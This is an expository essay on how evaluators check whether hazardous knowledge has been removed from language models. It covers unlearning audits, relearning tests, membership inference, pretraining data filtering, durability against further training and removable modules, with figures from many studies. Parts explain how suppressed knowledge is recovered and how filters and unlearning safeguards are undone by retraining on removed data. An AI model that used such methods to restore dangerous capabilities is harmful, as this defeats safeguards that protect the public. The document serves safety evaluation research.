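The simplest check is to ask the model questions that the forget set answers. In the general procedure that *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes, the evaluator asks the unlearned model questions related to the forget set and compares its behaviour with that expected of a model that never saw those data. Many of the methods the paper surveys take the questions directly from the forget set. The evaluator needs these questions, the correct answers and ordinary access to the model, but not its parameters.

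Evaluators can try harder to draw out hidden knowledge by choosing the wording that surrounds each question, but the wording can then supply some of the answers. Feng and colleagues examined a test in which a computer had searched for a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to place before every biology question. With it, an unlearned model answered almost 55% correctly. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions amount to

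1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

A sequence of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can encode roughly 1,500 bits, so in principle the text was long enough to hold all the answers the model got right.

Feng and colleagues then showed that this can happen in practice. They trained a copy of a small model on the test questions until it had memorised them, and searched for a text that worked well on that copy. Placing that text before the same questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They recommend that evaluators add as little information as possible to a model while testing it. Added information can make successful unlearning look like suppression.

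### Looking inside the model

An evaluator with access to the parameters can examine what happens inside the model as it processes a text. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych developed an audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (January 2026). They fed texts from inside and outside the forget set to both the original model and the unlearned one, and recorded each model's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each model's activity to predict which texts came from the forget set. If the probe can still distinguish these texts using the unlearned model's activity, some trace of the forgotten data remains.

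The audit divides the information in the original model into two parts:

information in the original = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

Residual knowledge is the part that both models share. Goel and colleagues estimate it by requiring the two probes to agree in their guesses. Residual knowledge can be at most one bit because the probes answer a yes-or-no question. Five unlearning methods left between 0.08 and 0.41 bits in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while a model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits.

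Tests of the models' outputs sometimes ranked the methods differently than measurements of residual knowledge did. On a Gemma model, one method scored 0.73 for how closely the outputs resembled those of a retrained model but left 0.23 bits of residual knowledge, while another scored 0.56 and left 0.07 bits. Goel and colleagues call a change in outputs that leaves residual knowledge "shallow unlearning". They also found that residual knowledge predicted how well two known recovery techniques worked. The correlations were 0.45 to 0.71 across three families of models, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a model had seen particular data.

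The ranking of these estimates is more reliable than their exact sizes. All five methods started from the same original model, so unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for each, but the published totals for the Llama model range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The probes also measure whether the model's activity distinguishes forgotten texts from others, not whether the model retains their content. This matters little in the main experiment, where both groups of texts describe the same kind of invented author, but it could matter a great deal with hazardous data, because even a model that had learned no virology might distinguish a virology paper from a recipe.

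Goel and colleagues argue that developers and regulators who want proof of removal must have access to a model's internals. They compare testing outputs to trying to break into a program from outside, and their own audit to reviewing its source code, which gives much stronger assurance. Their estimate of residual knowledge is a lower bound, so a high figure proves that information remains, but a low one does not prove that it has gone. RMU, which Li and colleagues proposed along with the WMDP benchmark, left the least residual knowledge in the audit. Deeb and Roger note that probes also found little in models treated with RMU, yet people could still extract the knowledge. Goel and colleagues' audit also requires more material than questioning does. The evaluator needs the forget set, comparable harmless texts and the parameters of both the new model and the original, which contains everything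 the developer wanted to remove.

### Relearning tests

Deeb and Roger's own test, from 2024, looks for knowledge that probes miss. They assembled facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then trained it again on four fifths of the facts and asked about the remaining fifth. If the model had lost the facts, learning some of them again should not bring back the others. They measured

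recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model,

after giving both models the same further training. For facts that the models had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method they tested that kept the model useful for other tasks. Most of the knowledge had been hidden.

The test uses the facts twice, first to train the model and then to score it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the usual design, in which evaluators expose the model to a limited part of the unlearned data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten answers also returned after training on records in the same format about other people or things. Evaluators may therefore be able to train the model on harmless material, but they would still need the forgotten facts to check whether they had come back.

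A relearning test can also teach the model something new. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors, then tested it on other invented authors. The model could not have known the answers, because it was older than the inventions, but its accuracy rose significantly. Something in the way the questions were written must have helped it guess. To rule this out, an evaluator needs a control model that never had the knowledge and receives the same further training. Deeb and Roger included one for a set of randomly generated birthdays. The control's accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the training had taught it little.

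Even with a control, a relearning test can miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if an unlearning method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because uncovering some facts would not help uncover the rest. The test also works only for facts that are independent of one another. Much hazardous knowledge consists of skills, and they say a skill such as programming would be hard to divide into independent parts.

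### Comparison with a retrained model

A model retrained without the forget set shows how a model behaves when those data have never influenced it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes comparing an unlearned model with such a model as the gold standard in older research on unlearning, but calls retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models. Someone can build this reference model without having the forget set if they have the rest of the training data, a reliable way to exclude the forget set, the original training procedure and enough computing power to repeat it. However, the evaluator needs the forget set, or questions based on it, to compare the retrained and unlearned models where they might differ.

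Mathematicians have tried to replace the comparison with a proof. An unlearning method achieves *ε*-certified forgetting, as Xue and colleagues define it, if for every set *S* of possible models

e^(−*ε*) ≤ P(unlearned model is in *S*) ÷ P(retrained model is in *S*) ≤ e^*ε*.

With *ε* = 0.1, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely or 9.5% less likely after unlearning than after retraining. Most such proofs assume a much simpler kind of training than language models undergo, although some recent ones relax this assumption. With a proof, the evaluator would not need to test on the forget set, but would still have to establish from training records that the developer ran the method.

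Gulati and Wunder's *Deletion You Can Check* (November 2026) shows what can go wrong without a retrained model. It examines a common test based on membership inference, which tries to determine whether particular records were in a model's training data. The evaluator scores the deleted records and a comparison group of records that the model was never trained on. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted record scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison record. If it is close to 0.5, the score does not distinguish the groups, and evaluators usually conclude that the model has forgotten the deleted records. A result near 0 or 1 means that the two groups' scores differ.

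Gulati and Wunder score a record by dividing the model's error in predicting its words by the model's error before fine-tuning. For each experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on 1,000 records, designated 200 of them for deletion, and retrained a second copy from the same starting point on the other 800. They used two models and two collections of texts, one of scientific abstracts and one of book excerpts. Before evaluating any unlearning method, they applied the membership test to the retrained copies. These copies had not been fine-tuned on the 200 records, so a sound test should have given a result between 0.45 and 0.55, the range Gulati and Wunder had fixed in advance.

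| Texts and model | Membership result for the retrained copy |
|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts, Llama | 0.474 |
| Scientific abstracts, Qwen | 0.473 |
| Book excerpts, Llama | 0.122 |
| Book excerpts, Qwen | 0.257 |
| Book excerpts, Qwen, corrected comparison group | 0.523 |

On the book excerpts, the test wrongly flagged models. The deleted records came from books the original models had probably seen in pre-training, while the comparison records came from books they probably had not, so the test was detecting a difference between the two collections of books. When Gulati and Wunder took a new comparison group from the same collection as the deleted records, the result for the Qwen model rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this correction after seeing the problem, and for only one of the two models, so it does not prove that every test based on these books fails.

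The opposite mistake is more worrying for hazardous knowledge. On the scientific abstracts, four of the seven strengths tested for one unlearning method gave an average membership result near 0.5. All four had wrecked the model, which treated deleted and unseen records alike because it could no longer predict anything. Its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on the records it was supposed to keep had risen by a factor of between about 13 and 49 million.

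Gulati and Wunder therefore add two conditions. The model must stay useful, with perplexity at most 10% higher than before, and the change must be concentrated on the deleted records. They measure the second condition as

shift = (error of the unlearned model − error before unlearning) ÷ (error of the retrained copy − error before unlearning),

where every error is the average error on the deleted records. A shift of 0 means that nothing happened and a shift of 1 matches retraining. The unlearned model needs a shift of at least 0.5, while its error on the remaining records may move by no more than 0.2 on the same scale. They also found that an ordinary update with new data, which deleted nothing, produced a shift of 0.06 to 0.13. None of the versions of three unlearning methods that they tested on the abstracts met all the conditions.

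This audit requires the deleted records, because both the membership result and the shift are measured on them. It also requires the retrained copy, to establish what result to expect after a genuine deletion and to set the scale for the shift. Making the copy took little compute here, since the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and retraining took 150 steps. Gulati and Wunder suggest that evaluators need retrained copies only to validate the test, and can then apply it to many deletion requests.

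They limit their claim to fine-tuning because the evaluator must know exactly which records went into the model and be able to repeat the training without some of them. People outside the developer can usually do neither for pre-training. In the case of the book excerpts, the retrained copy that passed the corrected test had probably been trained on the same books in pre-training, so its result of 0.523 doesn't show whether it still holds knowledge of their contents. Fine-tuned knowledge may also be easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of three methods. Goel and colleagues also worked with fine-tuned models, so their figures may be too favourable as a guide to hazardous knowledge from pre-training.

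### Evidence of deletion can reveal what was deleted

A developer who deletes data may want to prove it to someone else. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, also published in November, call this auditability and treat it as a fourth requirement for unlearning. The usual three are that the model forgets the right data, keeps its other abilities and does not reveal to outsiders which data it has forgotten. To measure auditability, the developer compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each token of an answer:

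gap = average of [log P(token, original model) − log P(token, unlearned model)].

The gap should be large for answers in the forget set and close to zero elsewhere. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on questions about invented authors. Four methods met three of the four requirements, and none met all of them.

A large gap shows that the developer changed how the model treats the forget set. It is little evidence that the hazardous knowledge is gone, because suppression also makes the forgotten answers less likely. RMU scored close to the maximum of 1 for auditability on most of these tests, even though Deeb and Roger had recovered most of what models seemed to lose under RMU.

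Tiwary and colleagues improve the weaker methods by training the model until the gap reaches 6, at which point the original model assigns each token of a forgotten answer about 400 times the probability that the new one does. This makes the deletion easy to demonstrate, but also easier for an outsider to detect. They found that an outsider's advantage, on a scale from 0 (pure guessing) to 0.5 (certainty), rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for one method and from 0.10 to 0.30 for another.

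They then hide the gap from users. In the finished system, the original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects the draft and tries again if the gap is too large. This reduces the outsider's advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven methods, and the system does well on the tests of forgetting. However, the original model still writes the answers, and the unlearned model only detects forbidden ones. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the system has removed nothing, and anyone who stole all of it would have all the knowledge its developer claimed to have deleted.

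Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that someone who obtained the parameters of either model might use the gap to extract the exact data that a person had asked the developer to delete. They rely on the developer to keep both models secret and warn against using the method on models that anyone can download.

Even perfect deletion leaves evidence of this kind. Gulati and Wunder compared models before and after exact retraining, and used the change in error on each record to guess which records had been deleted. Their two best detectors ranked a deleted record above a retained one more than 99% of the time. But deleted records are rare. If one record is deleted for every 100 retained, a detector that catches 97% of deletions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about as many false alarms as correct detections. At that ratio, Gulati and Wunder project that between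 37% and 79% of the records their detectors flag would be deletions.

The person making the comparison must also have candidate records to try. For personal data, a company's employee might have a list of customers, but for hazardous data the candidates are the dangerous texts themselves, so a thief who already holds them gains less. The comparison could still show which of many texts a developer considered dangerous enough to remove, the sort of attention hazard Bostrom describes. An evaluator who keeps both versions of a model for auditing has to protect the pair as well as the forget set.

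### What the evaluator has to keep

The first premise of the argument for keeping hazardous knowledge is that a check must give a different result if the model has the knowledge. By this standard, a low score on plain questions does not prove that the knowledge was removed. The other checks meet the standard to different degrees, and each requires different things of the evaluator.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | What a clean result can miss |
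|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions and answers from the forget set | Suppressed knowledge |
| Internal inspection | Forget set, harmless texts, both models | Knowledge that the probes cannot read |
| Relearning | Forgotten facts for scoring, training material, a control model | Facts hidden separately from one another |
| Retrained reference model | Forget set or questions about it, the reference model | The same knowledge learned from other documents |

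The second premise, that such a check needs reference data containing the knowledge, holds for every row, though the amount of data can be small. Deeb and Roger scored each relearning test on 157 questions, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points over two runs. If a retrained reference model really lacks the knowledge, it adds no new danger, so an evaluator can keep it more safely than the original model.

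Xue and colleagues describe two checks that need even less. One compares the model's statements about a person or thing with an encyclopedia-style summary, which may be enough to detect that the model still knows the subject in outline. But a summary of a weapon's design that omitted the dangerous details could not show whether the model knew them. The other check requires the developer to hide a statistical watermark in texts before training. A model trained on those texts reproduces the watermark in its own writing and stops after successful unlearning, so the owner of the texts needs only a secret key to test for it. This verifies that the marked texts no longer influence the model, but it would miss the same knowledge learned from an unmarked text.

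If the developer destroys the forget set and every question based on it after unlearning, they keep the old scores and can still retrain a reference model from the remaining data. But nobody can then compare that model with the unlearned one on the forgotten subject. Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after later changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, because forgotten knowledge may return. With the original data destroyed, each repeat would require new reference data.

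Evaluators would also be unable to retest old claims with better methods. Li and colleagues released a model treated with RMU whose scores on hazardous biology and computer security had fallen sharply. Because the WMDP questions were still available, Deeb and Roger could later run their relearning test on that model, and they recovered most of the lost accuracy.

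## Data filtering and what remains outside the model

The main attraction of data filtering is that a model cannot hide knowledge it never acquired. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, argues that a model ignorant of dangerous subjects would be little help even to someone who had defeated all its safeguards. With filtering, unlike unlearning, the developer never trains the model to do badly on the material evaluators use to test it, so a low score is better evidence of ignorance.

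The knowledge still exists outside the model, however. A developer has to describe, find and store the dangerous documents to keep them out of the model's training data. The developer then usually trains a second model on data that includes them, to check whether the filtering worked.

### Inside a filtering pipeline

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a complete pipeline in *Deep Ignorance*, the research paper behind the blog post. As a stand-in for more dangerous material, they wanted to remove biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

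The pipeline starts with labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 scientific documents that accompany the WMDP questions and that the benchmark's creators share only with registered users. They also assembled a collection of 198,184 documents, in which experts had labelled the examples of the target subject and of ordinary biology, and a language model had labelled general text. A developer holds the knowledge most directly in labelled examples, because they contain it in readable text, marked as the material to avoid.

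A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 example documents, and a simple program searched the training text for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into training. These made up 91.58% of the documents in the main training phase. A classifier, a small model trained on the larger collection, then scored each remaining document, and the pipeline removed those above a threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the language model.

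How much hazardous knowledge a filter contains depends on its design. A list of terms explains nothing, but it shows which topics worry specialists, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard. A classifier can recognise a dangerous document without being able to write one. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025), in which the researchers also tried a filter that does contain hazardous knowledge. They trained a "canary model" on harmful documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the canary predicted the words of a new document much better than an ordinary model did, the document probably covered the same subject. A canary model has to learn the hazardous text to work, so anyone who keeps this filter also keeps a model with hazardous knowledge. The researchers eventually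 chose an ordinary classifier instead.

Testing the filter requires hazardous material too. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they gave WMDP questions to a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one without the usual training to refuse, and used its answers as the harmful examples. They also read samples of the real training text that the filter had flagged.

The last product of the pipeline is the set of removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed every document the list of terms had caught, without using the classifier. This came to 8.42% of documents in the main training phase. Most of the removed documents are harmless, because a cautious filter removes far more than it needs to. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier has a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%. If it flags 1,000 documents, about 440 belong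 to the target subject and 560 do not, while about 9 other documents on the subject remain in the training data.

The removed documents contain no new information, because all of them were already in the training text, much of it collected from the web. But the filter has gathered them in one place, so someone looking for dangerous biology would have much less to read than in the whole training text, and less still if the documents were sorted by score. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the removed documents out of caution.

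Developers have reasons to keep the removed documents rather than delete them once training starts. Some of the documents can be used during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text, and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. Their method needs those documents until training ends. Developers may also want the removed documents for a second version of the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one, which a developer could make by training the filtered model on the removed documents.

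### What filtering did to the models

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger initial pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. On the WMDP questions, the unfiltered model answered 33.7% correctly and the filtered model 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Guessing gives 25%, so the filtered model kept

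(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 67%

of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The filter had removed about a third of it, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, prose or code. The effect is real but small in absolute terms, partly because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with.

The same study gives a reason not to judge a filter by its accuracy on labelled examples. A large model following written instructions did best at classifying the generated documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it to recheck documents that their smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting language model did slightly better on the WMDP questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ from the generated ones. They discovered the failure only by training models and testing them on questions about the removed subject.

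O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect in larger models, of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained an unfiltered model until it answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, then trained filtered models of the same design on the same amount of text. They tested the models on two subsets of the questions. The first excluded questions that make sense only with all four options in view, and the evaluator compared the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored around chance on this test. The second test was ordinary multiple choice, without the questions that other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The filtered models again did worse than the unfiltered one, but by a smaller margin. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

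Removing whole documents can discard a long, useful article because of one dangerous paragraph, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology, the field closest to it. Their classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one variant, the model could read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. The other variant replaced them with a blank placeholder.

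They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

For the largest model, replacing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. Each further improvement in prediction takes much more computing power than the last, so a moderate difference in performance corresponds to an enormous ratio, and the first figure does not mean that the model knew 7,000 times less. The exam results are easier to interpret. The largest models trained on filtered text scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine did not noticeably fall.

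These results depended on good labels. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to the labels, filtering became substantially less effective, and the first few errors reduced its effectiveness the most. The labels came from models far more capable than the ones being trained, and Rathi and Radford point out that this gap becomes harder to maintain as the filtered models grow. A developer filtering text for the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label it.

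Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere applied filtering to a different kind of model, the protein language model (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. The researchers needed no classifier to find viral proteins, because a public database records which organism each protein comes from. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on several filtered versions. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

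One of their tests asked how well a model ranks the effects of mutations, compared with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 a useless one. At 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins lowered the average correlation across 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124, and left 186 non-viral sets almost unchanged. The gap had opened as the models grew:

| Gain in correlation from the smallest to the largest model | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
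|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Filtered | 0.071 | 0.231 |

At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but impaired the prediction of viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. When a filter covered only some viruses, it mostly affected predictions for the families it removed. An evaluator who tested such a model on neighbouring families might therefore see no effect.

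The study has two limits that matter for evaluators. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may account for some differences between model sizes. They also measured how well the models predict features of viral proteins, not how much the models would help someone cause harm.

Together, the four studies provide good evidence that filtering can selectively reduce what a model learns, but less evidence about the models that companies sell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some undesired capabilities, but notes that it is difficult with very large datasets because of its cost, errors and effect on data quality. O'Brien and colleagues add that several leading developers had mentioned filtering publicly, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result.

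### The unfiltered reference model

To measure a filter's effect, all four studies relied on material about the removed subject and a model that had been allowed to learn that subject.

| Study | Source of the labels | Models compared | Material for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Harmful and harmless examples | Pairs trained on equal numbers of examples | WMDP questions |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Experts and a language model | Filtered and unfiltered, 6.9 billion parameters | Two subsets of the WMDP biology questions |
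| Rathi and Radford | More capable models | Filtered and unfiltered at each size | Medical articles and exam questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues | A public database | Filtered and unfiltered at each size | Viral proteins kept out of training, laboratory measurements |

The unfiltered model matters because the effect of a filter is a difference:

effect = score of the unfiltered model − score of the filtered model.

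Chen and colleagues' filtered model scored 30.8% on the WMDP questions. If they had trained only that model, they could not have told from the score whether the filter had removed a third of the model's knowledge, nearly all of it, or none. Maiwald and colleagues identify the same problem in an earlier study of a genome model whose developers had left some viruses out of its training data. The study showed that further training could improve the model's performance, but nobody knew how well an unfiltered version would have performed, so the effect of the original filter remained unknown.

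An evaluator might reply that if a model scores at chance on a good test of hazardous knowledge, the public is equally safe whether the filter or something else caused its ignorance. The evaluator still has to show that the test is good, and the most direct way is to give it to an unfiltered model. The unfiltered model serves as a positive control, like the sample known to be infected that laboratory technicians use to check that a medical test can detect an infection. If the unfiltered model also scores at chance, the test can't distinguish knowledge from ignorance in models of that size, and the filtered model's low score is not evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

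Rathi and Radford tried their exam questions on smaller models and found that even the unfiltered ones were too weak for the scores to reveal anything about the filter, so they used the exams only for models of 1.8 billion parameters. In the protein study, filtering had no significant effect on the mutation test below 650 million parameters. An evaluator who saw only a small filtered model fail that test might have attributed the failure to the filter, even though unfiltered models of that size failed too.

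For a fair comparison, the two models must differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Filtering shrinks the training text, so a filtered model could do worse because it was trained on less. Chen and colleagues solved this by starting with a larger pool of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some documents a second time, and in one version they also replaced the removed documents with others that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier. These replacements kept the amount of scientific text similar, so that a lower score would reflect the missing subject and not a general shortage of science.

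The models should also be the same size, because a filter's effect changes with model size. Training a second model is affordable when the model is small, but for a leading commercial model it would mean paying for another full training run. A developer could instead train pairs of small models and extrapolate. The studies agree that filtering tends to become more effective as models grow, but the largest models of known size in the four studies had 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model learned a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

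An unfiltered model of the same size is also the model that the filter was supposed to prevent. The danger depends on how capable the model is. O'Brien and colleagues released theirs publicly, noting that it was weaker than existing open models, whereas Maiwald and colleagues released none of their models. An unfiltered version of a leading model would need the same protection as any other system with hazardous knowledge. The developer could delete it after recording its scores, but an evaluator with a better test would then have no positive control for that test.

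### Why durability needs the removed data

A safeguard is durable if it survives deliberate attempts to undo it. Durability matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, since the developer cannot control what people do with their copies. Retraining a filtered model on the removed data can restore its performance at modest cost, as Maiwald and colleagues found for proteins.

Researchers measure the durability of a filter by how much further training the filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. This requires an unfiltered model, a test of the removed subject to compare the two models, and material for the further training. If the evaluator uses only loosely related material because the removed data are gone, the filtered model may improve slowly or not at all. The evaluator would then report that the safeguard is durable, even though an adversary with better material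 could easily undo it.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-supplied test gives only a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve. But an evaluator who has the removed data at least avoids the most obvious way of underestimating the adversary.

The evaluator could try to avoid the problem by measuring durability on a harmless subject and assuming that the dangerous one behaves the same way. Glarou and Jaggi measured durability on medicine. In their smallest models, of 113 million parameters, regaining the lost performance took about 3 times as much training after training against the removed documents as after filtering alone. In their largest, of about 1 billion, it took about 20 times as much. A method that unlearned medicine after training reached a factor of only about 1.5 at the larger size. These are useful comparisons between methods, but they do not establish how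 durable any of the methods would be for another subject.

Two findings suggest that results about a filter's durability do not fully carry over from one setting to another. First, durability depends on how recovery is defined. Glarou and Jaggi defined it by how well the model predicted medical articles. When they continued the training and tested the model on medical questions instead, their method matched token filtering. Second, the studies disagree about the effect of model size. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models needed a smaller share of the original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew with size. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training text and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Evaluators therefore have good reason to measure a filter's durability directly for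 the subject and model they are evaluating.

Durability also depends on how hard the removed data are to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data, more than computing power, may be the main obstacle for an adversary, and report that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to create. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimates because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. When knowledge is scattered or secret, the removed data that an evaluator needs to measure the safeguard are also what an adversary needs to defeat it. Stealing them from the evaluator would weaken the safeguard on every model that relied on that filter, including models already released.

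### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering controls what a model learns during training, but people can also give a model information when they use it. They can paste a document into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers, or connect the model to a search engine that adds documents automatically. A filtered model can still read and reason, so it can use a passage on a subject that was missing from its training data.

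O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject. They had another language model write each question from the summary of a scientific paper, so that an expert would know the answer but a layperson would need the summary to find it. The models saw only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the summary in the open-book version. The filtered models lacked the knowledge in their parameters, but they did well on the open-book test, as the unfiltered one did.

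A technique called circuit breaking reduced models' ability to use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. It alters a trained model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject, whether or not the model already knew the subject. Models with both data filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt. However, none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with supplied text.

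A filtered model can still use a dangerous passage that someone pastes into its prompt. That person already has the passage, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a search engine could use such passages without a model. The model might still help by explaining a difficult text or combining several. Filtering offers more protection when the missing knowledge is hard to find.

An evaluator has to decide whether to report on the model alone or on the whole product, including its search engine and other tools. A closed-book test can support the claim that the model's parameters lack some knowledge. A claim about the whole product requires an open-book test, with those tools switched on, and the result may change whenever someone adds a document to the web or a database. The open-book test also requires more reference data, because the evaluator needs the passages as well as the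 questions and answers.

O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in this limitation for companies that run models on their own computers. Such a company could keep dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, in a separate database and connect the filtered model to it only for trusted users. The knowledge would stay out of the model itself, but the company would have to maintain a searchable collection of it.

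Models trained on filtered text also retain a general sense of the subject they missed. Rathi and Radford trained simple probes on their models' internal activity and found that the filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as the unfiltered ones, but were much worse at telling texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. This general sense of the subject is useful for safety training. Models trained on text with a placeholder in place of medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The probe results also confirm that a probe can identify a subject in a model that never learned it.

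### Removable parameters

Filtering fails when dangerous documents are unlabelled, because the model learns from them like any others. Missing labels are less of a problem for methods that confine a subject to removable parameters. Once training on labelled documents has stored knowledge of a subject in these parameters, unlabelled documents on it tend to change the same parameters, an effect researchers call absorption.

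Roland and colleagues compared filtering with removable modules when only half of the training text was labelled. They measured how much of a removed subject remained as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance, so 1 means the removal had no effect. The result was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for removable modules. Shilov and colleagues found a similar advantage with a realistic classifier when they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same performance on other subjects, their model had less knowledge of biology than models trained with a narrow or broad filter. Their method made training about 6% less efficient.

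In exchange, the developer has to train a model that has knowledge of the subject. Before Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero, their model still has everything it learned from the labelled documents. In Roland and colleagues' system, the version with this knowledge is one of the products, because the developer trains once and then switches modules on or off for different users. In their experiments, this took a fifth as much training as five separate filtered models. Gradually increasing a module's influence from zero to its normal strength also restored knowledge of the subject without changing general performance.

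One modular model can stand in for both the filtered and the unfiltered version, so an evaluator could compare the two at full size without a second training run. In an experiment with children's stories, the measure was 0.61 for one switched-off topic, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never read stories on that topic, and averaged 0.95 for topics that were switched on. Roland and colleagues have tested the approach only up to 5 billion parameters, and do not know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

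A modular model lacks hazardous knowledge only when the modules that contain it are switched off. Testing the model with its virology module off does not show what the model could do for a customer who has the module on, or for a thief who copies the whole system. Before releasing a model for download, a developer can delete the module from the published copy, and an evaluator can then test that copy.

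## Training records as evidence of ignorance

So far, evaluators have tested what a finished model knows. They could instead check how the developer trained it. A food inspector who wants to know whether a cake contains nuts can send a slice to a laboratory, which needs samples of nut protein for comparison, or read the bakery's purchase records, which requires no samples. If training records could similarly show that a model never learned from hazardous material, evaluators would not need hazardous answers. Premise 3 of the argument, that no substitute gives the same assurance, would then be false.

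### The same weights from different data

An evaluator cannot work out a model's training history from the finished model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed why in the context of requests to delete personal data. At the time, many researchers counted a record as unlearned if the model's weights were close to what they would have been without that record in the training data.

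At each training step, the training program takes a batch of records, calculates how each one would change the model's parameters, and applies the average change. Suppose that two records would change a parameter by +3 and −1, for an average of +1. Another batch, whose records would change it by 0 and +2, has the same average and leaves the parameter at the same value. If, for every step that used a certain record, some batch without that record has almost the same average effect on every parameter, then training without the record can produce practically the same model. In that case, the weights cannot prove whether the record was used.

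Large batches make such coincidences more likely. If the changes that individual records call for have a total variance of *σ*², the average over *b* records has a variance of *σ*²/*b*, and

P(average lies at least *ε* from the overall mean) ≤ *σ*²/(*bε*²).

Two large batches from the same source will therefore probably both lie near the overall mean, and so near each other.

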